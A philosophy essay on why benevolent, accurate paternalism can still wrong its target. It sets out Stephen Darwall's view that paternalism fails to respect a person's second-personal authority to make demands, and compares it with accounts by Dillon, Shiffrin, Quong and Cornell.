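# Paternalism as a failure of respect: Stephen Darwall's second-personal account

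## Paternalism, respect and the question of why paternalism is wrong

Paternalism is interfering with someone, or deciding for her, without her consent and for her own good. Standard examples are a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor's keeping a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. The word comes from the Latin for father. Grill's *Paternalism* (2012) traces its early use to the late nineteenth century, when writers mostly applied it to benevolence within a hierarchy, such as that of a factory owner toward his workers. Philosophers now use it for benevolent restraint by anyone. Much of their argument goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which denied society any right to intervene in matters that concern only a person herself and others who consent.

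Much paternalism is easy to criticise because the paternalist is careless or has misread what the other person needs. But suppose he is kind, knows the facts and is right, and the woman he overrules, an adult of sound mind, ends up healthier or richer as a result. Many people think she may still have a complaint, but it is hard to say what it is, since she seems to have lost only the decision. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Stephen Darwall (2006) answers that paternalism of this sort is "primarily a failure of respect", because the paternalist ignores her authority to demand that others leave the choice to her.

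### What counts as paternalism

A common starting point is the analysis by Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person, X, acts paternalistically toward another, Y, by doing or omitting something when:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X has no consent from Y;
3. X's only reason is the belief that it will make Y better off, keep Y from becoming worse off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

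Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, applies the conditions to Frida, who wants to eat fried chicken and whose local government taxes fried food out of concern for its constituents' health. All three conditions hold because the tax discourages her, she never agreed to it, and its purpose is her well-being. It is much less clear whether the government has acted wrongly. Dworkin prefers a definition that contains no moral verdict, so that two people can agree that the tax is paternalistic and then argue about whether it is wrong. The alternative, as Grill describes it, is to define paternalism as whatever anti-paternalists object to. A neutral definition will probably include some acts that nobody minds and leave out some that people resent.

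None of the conditions is sharp. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to see any interference. The consent condition covers both people who object and people who never learn what someone did to them. Motives can also be mixed, as with a ban on drunk driving, which protects both the driver and everyone else on the road. Grill reports that some philosophers therefore apply the label "paternalistic" to reasons instead of acts. On their approach, the ban itself is neither paternalistic nor non-paternalistic, but appealing to the driver's own good to support it is paternalistic.

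Definitions of paternalism often add a fourth condition, that the paternalist considers herself in some way superior to the other person. Dworkin's definition omits it, which has the advantage of leaving open whether a low opinion of someone is part of what is wrong with paternalism or only tends to accompany it.

### Hard and soft paternalism

In Mill's best-known case, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. Seizing him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage is soft paternalism. If he knows and still wants to cross, perhaps to kill himself, holding him back is hard paternalism, meaning paternalism toward a competent adult whose choice is informed and voluntary. Usage varies. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) treats soft paternalism as a doctrine about when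 intervention is justifiable, while Grill's glossary applies both terms to the interventions themselves.

Some philosophers, including Joel Feinberg, do not count soft paternalism as paternalism. Their view is understandable, because the man who does not know the bridge is unsafe has not chosen to risk a fall, so the person who grabs him does not overrule any decision he has made about that risk. The puzzle about the kind and accurate paternalist concerns hard paternalism.

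Mill's explanation of why paternalism is wrong is partly practical. He thought that each person knows her own interest best and cares about it most, and that making choices develops her character. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, writing after a British government committee recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between adults in 1957, thought this too optimistic because people overlook consequences, act on passing desires and fall for subtle manipulation. But even if Mill was right about most people, his point about knowledge explains only why paternalists usually fail. When a paternalist succeeds, Mill's practical explanation leaves little to object to except that the person missed some practice in choosing.

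One reply is to deny that he made her better off. If independence, or other people's respect for it, is part of a person's good, then overruling her always harms her in some way, however much her health improves. Dworkin notes that some philosophers think of the good in this way. But a large enough gain in health would outweigh that harm, and she would again have nothing to complain of. The reply also gives no account of what respect is.

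### Two kinds of respect

Darwall's work on respect began with an apparent contradiction. Moral philosophers say that every person is entitled to respect, yet people also say that someone has earned or lost their respect. Darwall's solution in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), as Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, was that the word covers two different attitudes. Appraisal respect is a positive appraisal of a person or of her excellences of character, as when someone respects a colleague as a philosopher, and it varies with merit. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding how to act, and to act accordingly. People have it for the law, and for one another's rights, boundaries and decisions. Every person has an equal claim to recognition respect as a person, whatever her merits.

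A person can easily have one kind of respect without the other. A woman may think her brother's plan to put his savings into a restaurant is idiotic, tell him so, and still treat the decision as his. She has no appraisal respect for the plan but full recognition respect for him. Conversely, a surgeon who reveres a colleague's judgment might operate on her without asking. Respect also takes more than correct behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes a teenager who disdains adults but manipulates a friend's parents by behaving respectfully toward them as part of a scheme to get the car.

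Lingle accepts that one can respect a decision without thinking highly of it. She objects that Darwall never explains why both attitudes are kinds of respect, which makes their shared name look accidental. She proposes that the basic form of respect is an inclination to take another person's perspective because one values it, and that recognition respect for persons derives from this. If respecting someone's decisions ultimately derives from valuing their perspective, a paternalist's opinion of their judgment may matter more than Darwall's distinction suggests. Lingle's paper is, as she says, a sketch, and Darwall's distinction is still widely used.

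### The foot and the demand

Recognition respect for a person requires giving proper weight to the fact that she is a person. For Darwall, this includes recognizing her authority to make demands. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) explains the idea with the example of a man standing on someone else's foot.

A woman can give a man who is standing on her foot a reason to move by getting him to see that she is in pain and to sympathise. She need not speak to him, because a whimper would be enough. He then sees her pain as something bad that anyone who can end it has some reason to end, and he happens to be well placed to do so. Philosophers call this kind of reason agent-neutral.

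Or she can tell him that he has no right to stand there and demand that he get off. This gives him an agent-relative reason, one that applies to him as the person standing on her. He can sensibly accept it only if he accepts her authority to demand that he move, and then he must also accept that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays.

Darwall calls the reason behind the demand a second-personal reason, meaning a reason that exists only because someone has the authority to address a claim or demand to the agent. Authority here is the standing to make a demand that gives another person a reason to comply and makes him accountable for complying. Being accountable means being answerable to someone who may fittingly complain, blame or expect an apology. Darwall argues that each of these notions implies the others. Advice involves no such authority or accountability. A friend who recommends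 a diet is saying what there is reason to eat, and nobody owes her an explanation for ignoring it.

On Darwall's account, respecting people as persons requires accepting that one is accountable to them. A man might always follow a rule against stepping on people's feet, and give it priority over everything else, but deny that he answers to anyone for following it. He would not respect people as persons, because he would not recognise their authority to demand anything of him. Someone could likewise avoid paternalism by keeping to a private rule against meddling that he thinks he answers to no one for, and he too would lack recognition respect for the people he left alone.

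These notions are defined in terms of one another, so Darwall concludes that no premises that leave them out can entail a conclusion that contains them. Facts about what would be good for a person therefore cannot, on their own, settle what she may demand. He does not take this to refute utilitarianism, but he thinks utilitarians too must start from some assumption about the claims people can make on one another. A sceptic can accept all the definitions and still doubt that anyone has the authority they describe, so that authority needs a separate argument.

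### Resentment, indignation and guilt

People resent what someone did more often than they state a demand the way the owner of the foot does. In "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson called responses such as resentment, indignation and guilt reactive attitudes. When we have them, we treat a person as answerable for how he has behaved. Strawson contrasted them with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. Darwall takes from Strawson the idea that anyone who has a reactive attitude implicitly makes a demand, so a person who silently resents the man on his foot is already holding him to one.

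Strawson also described when we withdraw these attitudes. According to The Open University's summary, we sometimes excuse an action while still regarding the agent as, in general, an appropriate target of resentment. In other cases we excuse the agent because he was not fully responsible, either temporarily or because of who or how he is, as with a child or an addict.

### What an account of the wrong should explain

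An account of why paternalism is wrong should explain four things, beginning with why people can still object to paternalism that benefits them. One liberal argument, which Arneson records, is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad on the whole. An intervention that violates this right may still be justified. Van Oosterum adapts a case of Arneson's about Tom, a competent young man who wants to kill himself after a disappointment such as losing a job he coveted. Tom knows that he will probably change his mind, and he rejects his friends' appeals. Van Oosterum thinks it would be justified to stop him, and few readers will disagree. Van Oosterum also draws on David Owens's distinction between acting wrongly and wronging someone. A man who breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has stopped to help the victim of a car accident does the right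 thing, but he may still have wronged the friend. An account of paternalism should likewise allow that an intervention can be justified and still wrong the person it helps.

The person a paternalist overrules also has a better claim to an apology than anyone else who regrets the loss of welfare or autonomy. She would have no better claim if paternalism were wrong only because it left less of either in the world. Bystanders can blame the paternalist, but only she is in a position to resent the treatment or forgive it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall compares this difference to the two cases against O. J. Simpson. The people of California prosecuted him for murder, while Nicole Brown Simpson's estate and Ronald Goldman's parents brought the civil suit. In *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Stern (2014) counts among the attractions of Darwall's theory that it identifies a wrong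 to the victim beyond any harm, namely that someone has neglected her legitimate authority.

Mill placed the burden of proof on those who resist paternalism toward a child, but on those who defend it toward an adult of sound mind. Poor judgment cannot fully explain this difference, because many adults also judge badly about money, food or whom to marry, some of them worse than a sensible twelve-year-old would. If it did, relatives of a foolish adult would have the same latitude with that adult that parents have with a child. Strawson's remarks suggest another explanation, that others do not yet hold a child fully responsible.

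Finally, paternalism can occur without force. Grill distinguishes restricting someone's options from substituting one's own judgment for hers, and gives the example of doctors who transfuse blood into an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids it. The doctors remove no option that the patient was about to take. A doctor who tells a dying man that his illness is not fatal may be trying to influence only his mood, not any choice he makes. Nudges are milder. They change how a choice is presented, for example by putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a warning label does not interfere with anyone, but there is something morally dubious about subliminal messages that urge cinema audiences to buy fruit, even if the messages hardly work. A case that van Oosterum takes from the recent literature is harder to classify.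 Someone refuses a friend a loan because she is sure, and probably right, that he will spend it to his own harm, perhaps on drugs. The money is hers and she deprives him of nothing he had a right to, so by Dworkin's first condition this may not be paternalism, though he can still ask why his spending is any of her business.

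## Darwall's view: paternalism can be caring and still disrespectful

Darwall builds his argument on a case that involves no force or deception. A young girl protests against eating a healthy food, such as broccoli. Darwall thinks her parents may give the protest itself little weight, perhaps none. They should consider how unpleasant she will find the meal and how insisting will affect her in the long run, but these are facts about her welfare, and while she is young they may decide by her welfare alone. He then imagines the daughter in middle age, back in her parents' house, where they still want her to eat broccoli. Her will should now settle the question. Her parents disrespect her if they treat her will as less than decisive, and Darwall objects even to their urging her to eat the broccoli over her protests.

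Urging may be too mild to meet Dworkin's first condition, since the daughter can leave the broccoli on her plate. The case is useful because she loses hardly any liberty and might gain some health, so if she has a complaint, it can't be about how much she has lost.

### One or two thoughts too many

Darwall agrees that adults do better when they run their own lives, and that parents who care about a grown daughter should want that for her. The parents in his example take this into account. They reflect that making her own decisions matters a great deal to her well-being, but that diet matters too, and they conclude that on balance she will be better off if she eats her greens, even if she does so only because they keep on at her. Darwall thinks that parents who reasoned like this would almost certainly be mistaken, but his objection is that they have had "one or two thoughts too many", and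 it applies even if their conclusion is right.

The phrase adapts a remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a man who can rescue only one of two people in peril, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man has to work out that morality permits husbands to save their wives, he has had one thought too many. The parents in Darwall's example have worked out whether their daughter's freedom to choose her dinner is worth more to her than the vitamins. Counting her autonomy as part of her welfare gives them another item to weigh, but they still do the weighing for her.

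Giving her independence more weight doesn't help either. Suppose the parents decide that independence matters so much to her well-being that they should never mention vegetables again. The daughter can now eat in peace, but they leave her alone only because they think it is best for her, and a worrying article about heart disease might change their minds.

This is why Darwall thinks the main fault of paternalism is that it ignores a person's authority, rather than that the paternalist is likely to have misjudged the person's good. He thinks people have this authority only within certain limits. He cites Seanna Shiffrin's related view that the paternalist substitutes his own judgment for the other person's.

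### Welfare as what care aims at

Darwall needs a theory on which a person's good can differ from what she wants. If her good were simply whatever she wanted, the daughter who doesn't want broccoli would be better off without it, and her parents would just be mistaken about her welfare.

Darwall had argued for a theory of welfare in his book *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On this theory, what is good for a person is what it would be rational for someone to want for her, for her own sake, out of sympathetic concern for her. Darwall thus explains a person's good in terms of care, rather than defining care as the desire for her good. The theory doesn't list what is good for people, and it is compatible with fairly traditional answers. In *Darwall on Rational Care*, Raz (2006) groups it with his own view and T. M. Scanlon's, in a family he traces back to Aristotle.

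Darwall uses the example of an environmentalist to show how a person's will and welfare can diverge. She most wants a certain future for the planet, and she works tirelessly for results that will come long after her death. A friend who cares about her will want other things for her, such as good health, some rest and the sense that her work is going well. The friend may also hope that the forests survive, but it is hard to believe that their survival in a hundred years will benefit the environmentalist as much as she cares about it, or even at all. She isn't making a mistake, since people can rationally, and on full reflection, care about many things besides their own welfare. Better information or reasoning therefore won't make what they want match what is good for them.

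In the 2006 article Darwall assumes that preference theories of welfare are implausible and doesn't argue the point again. This assumption matters less than it may seem, because only the crudest preference theory rules out successful paternalism altogether. On a more careful version, a person's good is what she would want if she were informed and clear-headed. The daughter's actual refusal could then still conflict with her good, and her parents could still be right about what is good for her.

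Over the last century, many utilitarians and the economists who carry out cost-benefit analyses moved from measuring pleasure to measuring how far people get what they prefer. Darwall suspects they did this because they had come to feel that people have a claim to something like a vote on matters that concern them, not because they had changed their minds about what benefits people. In a footnote to his later article on law, he adds that one way to respect a person is to let his will govern us when it conflicts with his welfare. If Darwall is right, preference utilitarians have been presenting a claim as though it were a benefit. The usual explanation for the change is that economists doubted whether anyone could measure feelings, and Darwall sets it aside without refuting it.

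### Autonomy as benefit and autonomy as demand

The kind of autonomy at issue here is what Darwall calls personal autonomy, which a person has when she runs her life by the values she holds most dear. Philosophers have found two quite different kinds of value in it.

The first is autonomy as benefit, the good a person gets from making her own choices. For a utilitarian who, like Jeremy Bentham, counts only pleasure, this benefit is indirect. People who choose for themselves tend to end up with more pleasure, and they may enjoy the choosing. Mill seems to have treated autonomy as part of happiness itself. But for both, happiness is what finally matters, so a large enough gain in happiness can make up for lost autonomy.

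Autonomy as demand is a person's claim to make her own choices, whether or not making them benefits her. The middle-aged daughter has this claim, but a small child doesn't have it yet, even though a little independence might well be good for the child.

Darwall uses an example to show that a critic of utilitarianism can't capture the claim just by treating autonomy as good in itself, whether or not it makes people happier. Suppose a woman could interfere with A's autonomy, and that seeing her do so would shock B into giving up a plan to interfere with C's autonomy in the same way. If only the total amount of autonomy matters, she has no more reason to leave A alone than to interfere, because there will be one interference either way. If seeing it would deter two people instead of one, she has more reason to interfere. But A could surely object to having his life used to teach other people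 a lesson.

The reasons in this count are agent-neutral, like the reason that sympathy gives the man standing on someone's foot. For Darwall, a reason is agent-neutral if we can state it without mentioning the person who is to act on it, as with "it would relieve pain" or "it would prevent an interference". A reason is agent-relative if we have to mention that person, as with "it would relieve his own pain" or "it would keep his promise". A's claim gives the woman an agent-relative reason not to violate his autonomy herself, even if violating it would result in fewer violations overall. Philosophers call this kind of requirement a deontological constraint.

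Darwall notes that such a constraint may be pro tanto, meaning it always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it. So the case shows that A's claim gives the woman a reason that anyone who merely adds up interferences will miss, but not that she must leave A alone however many people she could save by interfering. Darwall needs a further step to show that A has any authority over her.

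### Advice, demands and four linked ideas

Like the owner of the foot, the daughter has two ways to make her parents stop. One is to argue that she will be better off if they leave her diet to her. If they believe her, they will see a reason to let her choose, and a neighbor or an aunt who could help bring that about would have the same reason. But this argument leaves her parents to judge what is good for her, and they may reply with evidence that eating vegetables would improve her health.

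Or she can tell them to back off. This gives them a reason of their own to respect her choice, whether or not they agree that it is good for her. Her grounds for refusing may be quite silly. Darwall holds that simply having these wishes is enough to give her parents reasons of their own, in addition to any reasons there are for her to eat broccoli or avoid it. If they discount her wishes because they are ill-founded, they fail to respect her as an equal.

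When she tells them to stop, she relies on four ideas: her authority, her demand, the second-personal reason it gives them, and their accountability to her. Darwall defines each in terms of the others. For instance, A has authority over B if and only if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is accountable to A for doing so.

The definitions are circular, so they can't teach the idea of answerability to someone who lacks it, but they can show what a person is already committed to. Suppose an uncle thinks the parents owe the daughter an apology. He is then committed to thinking that they are accountable to her, that she therefore had the authority to demand that they stop, and that her telling them to stop therefore gave them a reason to do it.

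Stern thinks Darwall may have the order of explanation wrong. In his variation on the foot example, a passer-by sees one man standing on another's foot and could easily help. The sufferer's pain seems enough to oblige the passer-by to help. Darwall could reply that the sufferer would rightly resent a passer-by who walked on, which implies that the sufferer could have demanded help. Stern accepts that the passer-by would wrong him but suggests that the wrong comes first and that any right to demand help follows from it. On this view, the daughter may demand that her parents stop because they are wronging her.

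Darwall answers a similar objection by saying that it leaves out a further wrong, disrespect for the authority of the person making the demand. This answer is more convincing in the broccoli case than in the foot case. A man who ignores someone's crushed toes has plainly done something bad, even apart from any disrespect for that person's authority. In the broccoli case, the harm to the daughter is so slight that it is hard to say what her parents did wrong, if not disregard her say in the matter.

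Her parents may still give advice. Darwall takes the distinction between counsel and command from Thomas Hobbes. An adviser makes a claim on someone's beliefs about what there is reason to do, while a person who makes a demand makes a claim on what the other does. When the parents mention that broccoli is good for the heart, they ask their daughter to believe something and leave her to decide whether to act on it.

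Darwall argues that a demand's authority doesn't depend on the reliability of the person making it, so it holds even against a paternalist who knows better. Advice and testimony do depend on reliability, so a witness with poor eyesight gives others little reason to believe his account. The daughter may know so little about nutrition that nobody should consult her about it, but she still has authority over what she eats. Her parents can't dismiss her refusal as bad testimony, because she was making a demand, not testifying about what is good for her.

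Expertise doesn't create authority either. Stern reports Darwall's example of a home cook who will make a better meal if he does everything an expert in Chinese cooking tells him. The cook has good reason to follow the expert's instructions, but the expert has no standing to insist that he does. A dietician in the family would be in the same position.

Darwall doesn't say when advice turns into the kind of urging he objects to, though the words "over her protests" suggest that it does so when the parents continue after their daughter objects. The first time they recommend broccoli, they may be telling her something she didn't know. By the tenth time, after she has asked them to stop, they have nothing new to tell her, and if she eats it, she will probably do so just to make them stop.

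### Who may complain

Other people besides the daughter can hold her parents to account. Darwall starts from Mill's remark that we call an act wrong only if we think the person who does it deserves some punishment, if only from other people's opinion or his own conscience. Darwall thinks "punishment" is often too strong a word, but he accepts the link between wrongness and accountability. If it is wrong to override someone's choices, everyone in the moral community has the standing to demand that others refrain. A neighbor who disapproves of the parents is making this demand, at least in imagination. The daughter can make it too, simply as a member of that community.

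She also has an authority that the neighbor lacks, because the choice her parents are pressing her about is hers. Darwall compares the two kinds of standing to two rights in John Locke's account of life without government. Anyone may punish a breach of the law of nature, but only the victim, or someone acting for the victim, may claim compensation. Her parents can acknowledge her individual authority by apologizing to her.

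In cases of paternalism the individual authority matters more than the shared one, because the person who has it can usually change what others may do. If the daughter likes the fuss and tells her parents to carry on, the neighbor has nothing to be indignant about. People who give way too easily are an exception. Darwall mentions the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who always defers to her husband, and says that people can fail to respect themselves by giving too little weight to their own wishes. A daughter who says "whatever you think, Mother" out of lifelong habit may be such a person, and then it is less clear that her permission changes what her parents may do.

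### Can care be a kind of respect?

So far, care has meant sympathetic concern for someone's welfare. In *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, Dall'Agnol (2006) asked Darwall where benevolent concern fitted into his theory. Darwall replied that caring and love have a significant role in ethics, but that he couldn't see how they could be a source of moral obligation. He thought that people have duties to help those in need, but that these duties rest on what people can demand of one another, not on what a benevolent person would feel moved to do.

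According to Stern, Darwall thinks care ethics is more impersonal than talk of rights and demands, which care ethicists often find too cold for families and friendships. His reason is that respecting someone's claims means taking account of her point of view, while someone can look after her interests without ever asking what she wants. Dall’Agnol, in his own account of care, says that it can degenerate into paternalism when a carer imposes her own views on a vulnerable person. "Degenerate" implies that paternalistic care is poor care, but for Darwall it could be attentive, accurate and excellent as care, and the daughter would still have grounds for complaint.

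A defender of care could define good care as requiring the recipient's endorsement. Then no paternalist could be giving good care. But people sometimes endorse things late. At seventy, the daughter might thank her parents for a habit they nagged her into when she was fifty. She would be agreeing that they had done her good, which Darwall never denied, but it wouldn't follow that the decision had been theirs to make.

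Robin Dillon offers a deeper challenge in *Respect And Care* (1992), where she proposes "a wedding of respect and care". She draws on Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, who had contrasted an ethics of attention to particular people and relationships with the impartial morality of justice. According to Stonestreet's *Love and Respect as Moral Attitudes and Practices of Recognition* (2019), Dillon argues that respecting something means perceiving and valuing it in a certain way, with feelings and dispositions to act that go with the valuing. Caring has the same features, so Dillon counts it as a type of respect.

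Dillon calls this type care respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has it cherishes its object as having profound and perhaps unique value, sees it as fragile or in need of special care, and acts, or holds back from acting, out of benevolent concern. An environmentalist can have care respect for nature, and people can have it for one another. It need not be partial. Vorhaus reports that Dillon thinks we can extend it to everyone, including the carer herself, so that nobody has to ruin her own life looking after others or sacrifice one person's well-being for another's.

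Parents with care respect for their daughter would probably leave the broccoli alone, because they would be paying attention to her in particular and would notice that a woman of fifty finds it humiliating to hear about her vegetables. But if they also see her as fragile, they may want to insist that she eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists think respect includes a duty to protect people from their own self-harming decisions. The definition of care respect doesn't settle what the parents should do when their sense of her dignity conflicts with their fear for her health. Either way, they will be acting on something they have perceived about her, and they needn't think they have to answer to her for it.

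Dillon is therefore right that care and respect aren't exclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that care respect could be a form of recognition respect as Darwall defined it in 1977. But by 2006 Darwall thought that respect for persons has an irreducible second-personal element, which care respect lacks. He can keep his contrast if he draws it more narrowly, between being concerned for someone, however reverently, and being accountable to her.

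Stonestreet comes closer to closing the gap. She holds that we respect someone by recognizing her as a person, and love her by recognizing the particular person she is, with her own projects, attachments and weaknesses. She describes a mathematics teacher, Jake Scott, who finds that respect between him and his students begins with some small personal detail. One boy wants to go by another name because he shares his given name with his father, whom he dislikes. A loving parent takes this much further. Good parents learn what interests their children partly because each child is a separate person, and they often come to share the interest.

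Parents who loved their daughter like that would hardly need her to tell them to back off. Darwall can reply that they hold back because they recognize her as a separate person, and that this part of love is respect. The reply is partly fair, since Stonestreet herself says that recognizing someone as a person often means letting her manage her own affairs. But it is a little too convenient, because if Darwall attributes all the restraint that loving people show to respect, care becomes paternalistic by definition.

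### Love and trust

Darwall gives love a much larger place in his later work. *The Heart & Its Attitudes* (2024) divides Strawson's reactive attitudes into two groups. Resentment, guilt and indignation are attitudes of the will, which go with demands and accountability. Love, trust, gratitude, hope, remorse, forgiveness and hurt feelings are attitudes of the heart. Mason Bizri (2025), in a review of the same title, describes the book as correcting the idea that we can understand personal relationships through accountability alone. She says that Darwall kept the attitudes of the will in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) but dropped those of the heart.

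Darwall now thinks that both groups are second-personal. A person with one of these attitudes is in effect calling to someone and looking for a reply, and would naturally express the attitude with the word "you", as in "thank you". Someone who resents an act makes a demand, while someone who loves or trusts another person invites her to respond, hoping she will be open in return.

So one form of care can be second-personal, though sympathetic concern by itself is not. A father can feel concern for a sleeping baby, or for strangers on the other side of the world, without seeking a reply. The parents in the broccoli case certainly have this concern. It is doubtful that they also have the sort of love Darwall describes in 2024, because people who invite a response should be prepared to hear "no, thank you", and these parents are not listening. Their daughter may be more hurt than resentful,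 feeling that after fifty years they still don't trust her to feed herself.

This weakens Darwall's original contrast, because he can no longer say that respect is second-personal and love isn't. He can still distinguish an invitation from a demand. A woman whose parents decline to trust her can be sad about it, but on Darwall's account she can't hold them to account for it, as she can when they ignore her demand that they leave her choices to her. A victim of paternalism therefore still needs the authority to make demands if her complaint is to call for an apology.

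Mason Bizri doubts that the enlarged category is coherent. Once Darwall separates "second-personal" from the authority to make demands, she can't see what the word adds to "reciprocating". Contempt also seems to call for a reply. Someone might express it by saying "you are shameful", and the fitting answer would be shame, yet Darwall counts neither contempt nor shame as a reactive attitude. Mason Bizri prefers to say that people hold one another to many expectations that aren't demands. When a friend falls short of the ideals of a friendship, disappointment can be fitting, and it treats him as responsible although he has violated no one's rights.

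Her proposal suggests a different reading of the broccoli case. Perhaps parents who nag a grown daughter fall short of what people may hope for between parents and adult children, and she is right to be disappointed in them, but it would be an overstatement to say that they have violated her rights. Many readers will find this closer to how such quarrels feel, but it fits other cases badly. A patient who discovers that her doctor has hidden a diagnosis to spare her distress will not just be disappointed in him. She will think that he had no right to keep it from her. Darwall's own example shows very well that people can care for someone, and even be correct about her welfare, and still treat her badly. The patient's case shows more clearly that what they ignored was her authority.

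## Views that find the disrespect in the paternalist's judgment

Other philosophers agree with Darwall that a kind and accurate paternalist can be disrespectful, but they locate the disrespect in her low opinion of the other person's judgment, or in what her behavior implies about it. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell describes a smoker whose friend removes his cigarettes before a trip. A version of this case helps distinguish the views. Suppose a man is packing for a weekend in a remote cabin with a friend. He is an adult of sound mind who knows the effects of smoking and intends to smoke all weekend. While he is out of the room, his friend takes the cigarettes from his bag for the sake of his health, without telling him.

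Part of his complaint is that she took his cigarettes, which has nothing to do with paternalism. He could make the same complaint if she had taken them because she had run out of her own. But many people in his place would think that taking them for his own good was a further offense. Seana Shiffrin, Jonathan Quong, Nicolas Cornell and Michael Cholbi give different accounts of that offense.

### Putting one's own judgment in place of another's

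Shiffrin (2000), whose view Darwall cites as related to his own, set it out in an article on contract law. Her definition, which Cornell quotes, has four parts. A behaves paternalistically toward B when:

1. A aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on the sphere in which B may legitimately act for herself;
2. what A does or omits substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's;
3. it concerns B's own interests, or other matters that legitimately lie within B's control;
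4. A does it on the grounds that her own judgment or agency is, or is likely to be, in some respect superior to B's.

The woman who takes the cigarettes meets all four conditions. Unlike Dworkin's definition, Shiffrin's doesn't require her to be acting for the smoker's good. Shiffrin gives the example of a person at an academic discussion who takes over someone else's question because she wants it formulated properly. She may care only about the discussion, not the questioner, yet she treats something that was his to do as something she had better do herself.

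This falls outside the usual meaning of "paternalistic", and many people would call it high-handed instead. The example is still useful because the questioner and the smoker seem to have much the same grievance, although only the smoker's friend is trying to help. Her benevolence therefore can't be what offends the smoker.

Shiffrin locates the offense in the paternalist's motive. She thinks paternalism is a special insult to competent adults, even when it violates no separate right, because the paternalist fails to respect their capacity to judge, their capacity to act, or the fact that they rightly control what is legitimately theirs. The third failure brings her very close to Darwall because it concerns whose business the matter is, not how well the person would manage it, and a person can have legitimate control over something she handles badly.

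Shiffrin wrote about paternalism to defend the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a court decline to enforce a contract whose terms are exploitative or manifestly unfair. Suppose a store sells a poor woman a sofa on credit, under a contract that lets it take back everything she has ever bought there if she misses a payment. She misses one, the store sues, and the judge refuses to enforce the contract. Critics call this paternalism because the customer is an adult who agreed to the terms, and the judge seems to be rescuing her from her own bargain.

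Shiffrin replies that the judge may have a reason unrelated to the customer's judgment. Enforcing the contract would use the court's power to help the store exploit someone, and the court can decline to take part in that. The judge need not think the customer chose foolishly. Perhaps no other store would give her credit and her children had nowhere to sit. Similarly, if a man's friend refused to drive him to buy cigarettes because she wanted nothing to do with the tobacco trade, he couldn't accuse her of doubting his judgment.

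Cornell reports that Peter de Marneffe sees a tension between this defense and a definition of paternalism based on motive. Under such a definition, a judge who refuses to enforce a contract out of pity for a customer she thinks gullible is acting paternalistically, however good the other reason for refusing is. So Shiffrin's argument shows that courts can apply the doctrine without paternalism, but not that any particular court does. That is probably enough to answer the charge that the doctrine is paternalistic by nature.

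### A negative judgment and equal status

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong defends John Rawls's kind of liberalism against liberals who want the state to promote good ways of living. He thinks the core of paternalism is a negative judgment about someone's ability to advance her own interests. According to Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), Quong has in mind the abilities to reason practically, exercise willpower and manage emotion.

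Quong prefers to speak of a negative judgment rather than a judgment of inferiority, because paternalists don't always think they would do any better. Suppose the smoker had wanted to quit. His friend might have thought he would give in by Saturday lunchtime, and known that in his place she would too. Cholbi replies that the friend would still think herself better placed than the smoker to help him do what he wants, and that this is enough to count as a judgment of superiority.

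Quong objects to the negative judgment on grounds of equality. Rawls thought of citizens as having a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of their own good. Someone who acts as though an adult lacked this capacity, even temporarily, treats him as having a lower moral status than other adults. On this view the woman wrongs the smoker by treating him as less than an equal, even if he is better off for it.

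This may seem a serious charge to make over a packet of cigarettes. She thinks that he has made a bad choice about smoking, not that he can't run his life. De Marneffe, in a passage that Cornell quotes with approval, says that mistakes in practical judgment are normal, and that thinking someone is making one implies only that he is imperfectly rational, like everyone else. She can think he is mistaken and still regard him as an equal, so Quong's argument must depend on what she does with her opinion, not merely on her having it.

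Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is wrong unless something outweighs it and we also have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world. These demands could become very large, because people act on low opinions of one another's judgment every day, mostly in small ways. But Quong can deny that we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world and say, as Darwall does about violating someone's autonomy, that the duty mainly concerns one's own conduct.

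### Insults that nobody intended

Cornell agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism is insulting, but he thinks the insult lies in the behavior's outward meaning, whatever the motive. One of his arguments relies on an example of Judith Jarvis Thomson's. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner, so he gives her what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her, since his wicked purpose can't make it impermissible to give her something she needs to live. Cornell argues that if intentions affect only how we should judge the agent, and paternalism affects whether an act is permissible, then paternalism can't be a matter of intention.

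Cornell argues that we use the idea of paternalism to decide what to do as well as to criticize people, so even someone who accepts the point about Alfred should not conclude that "paternalistic" is a criticism of people rather than of acts. A constituent who asks a legislator to vote against a motorcycle helmet law because it is paternalistic is giving her a reason against the law. It would be odd if she had to find out why her colleagues were voting for it before she could judge that reason.

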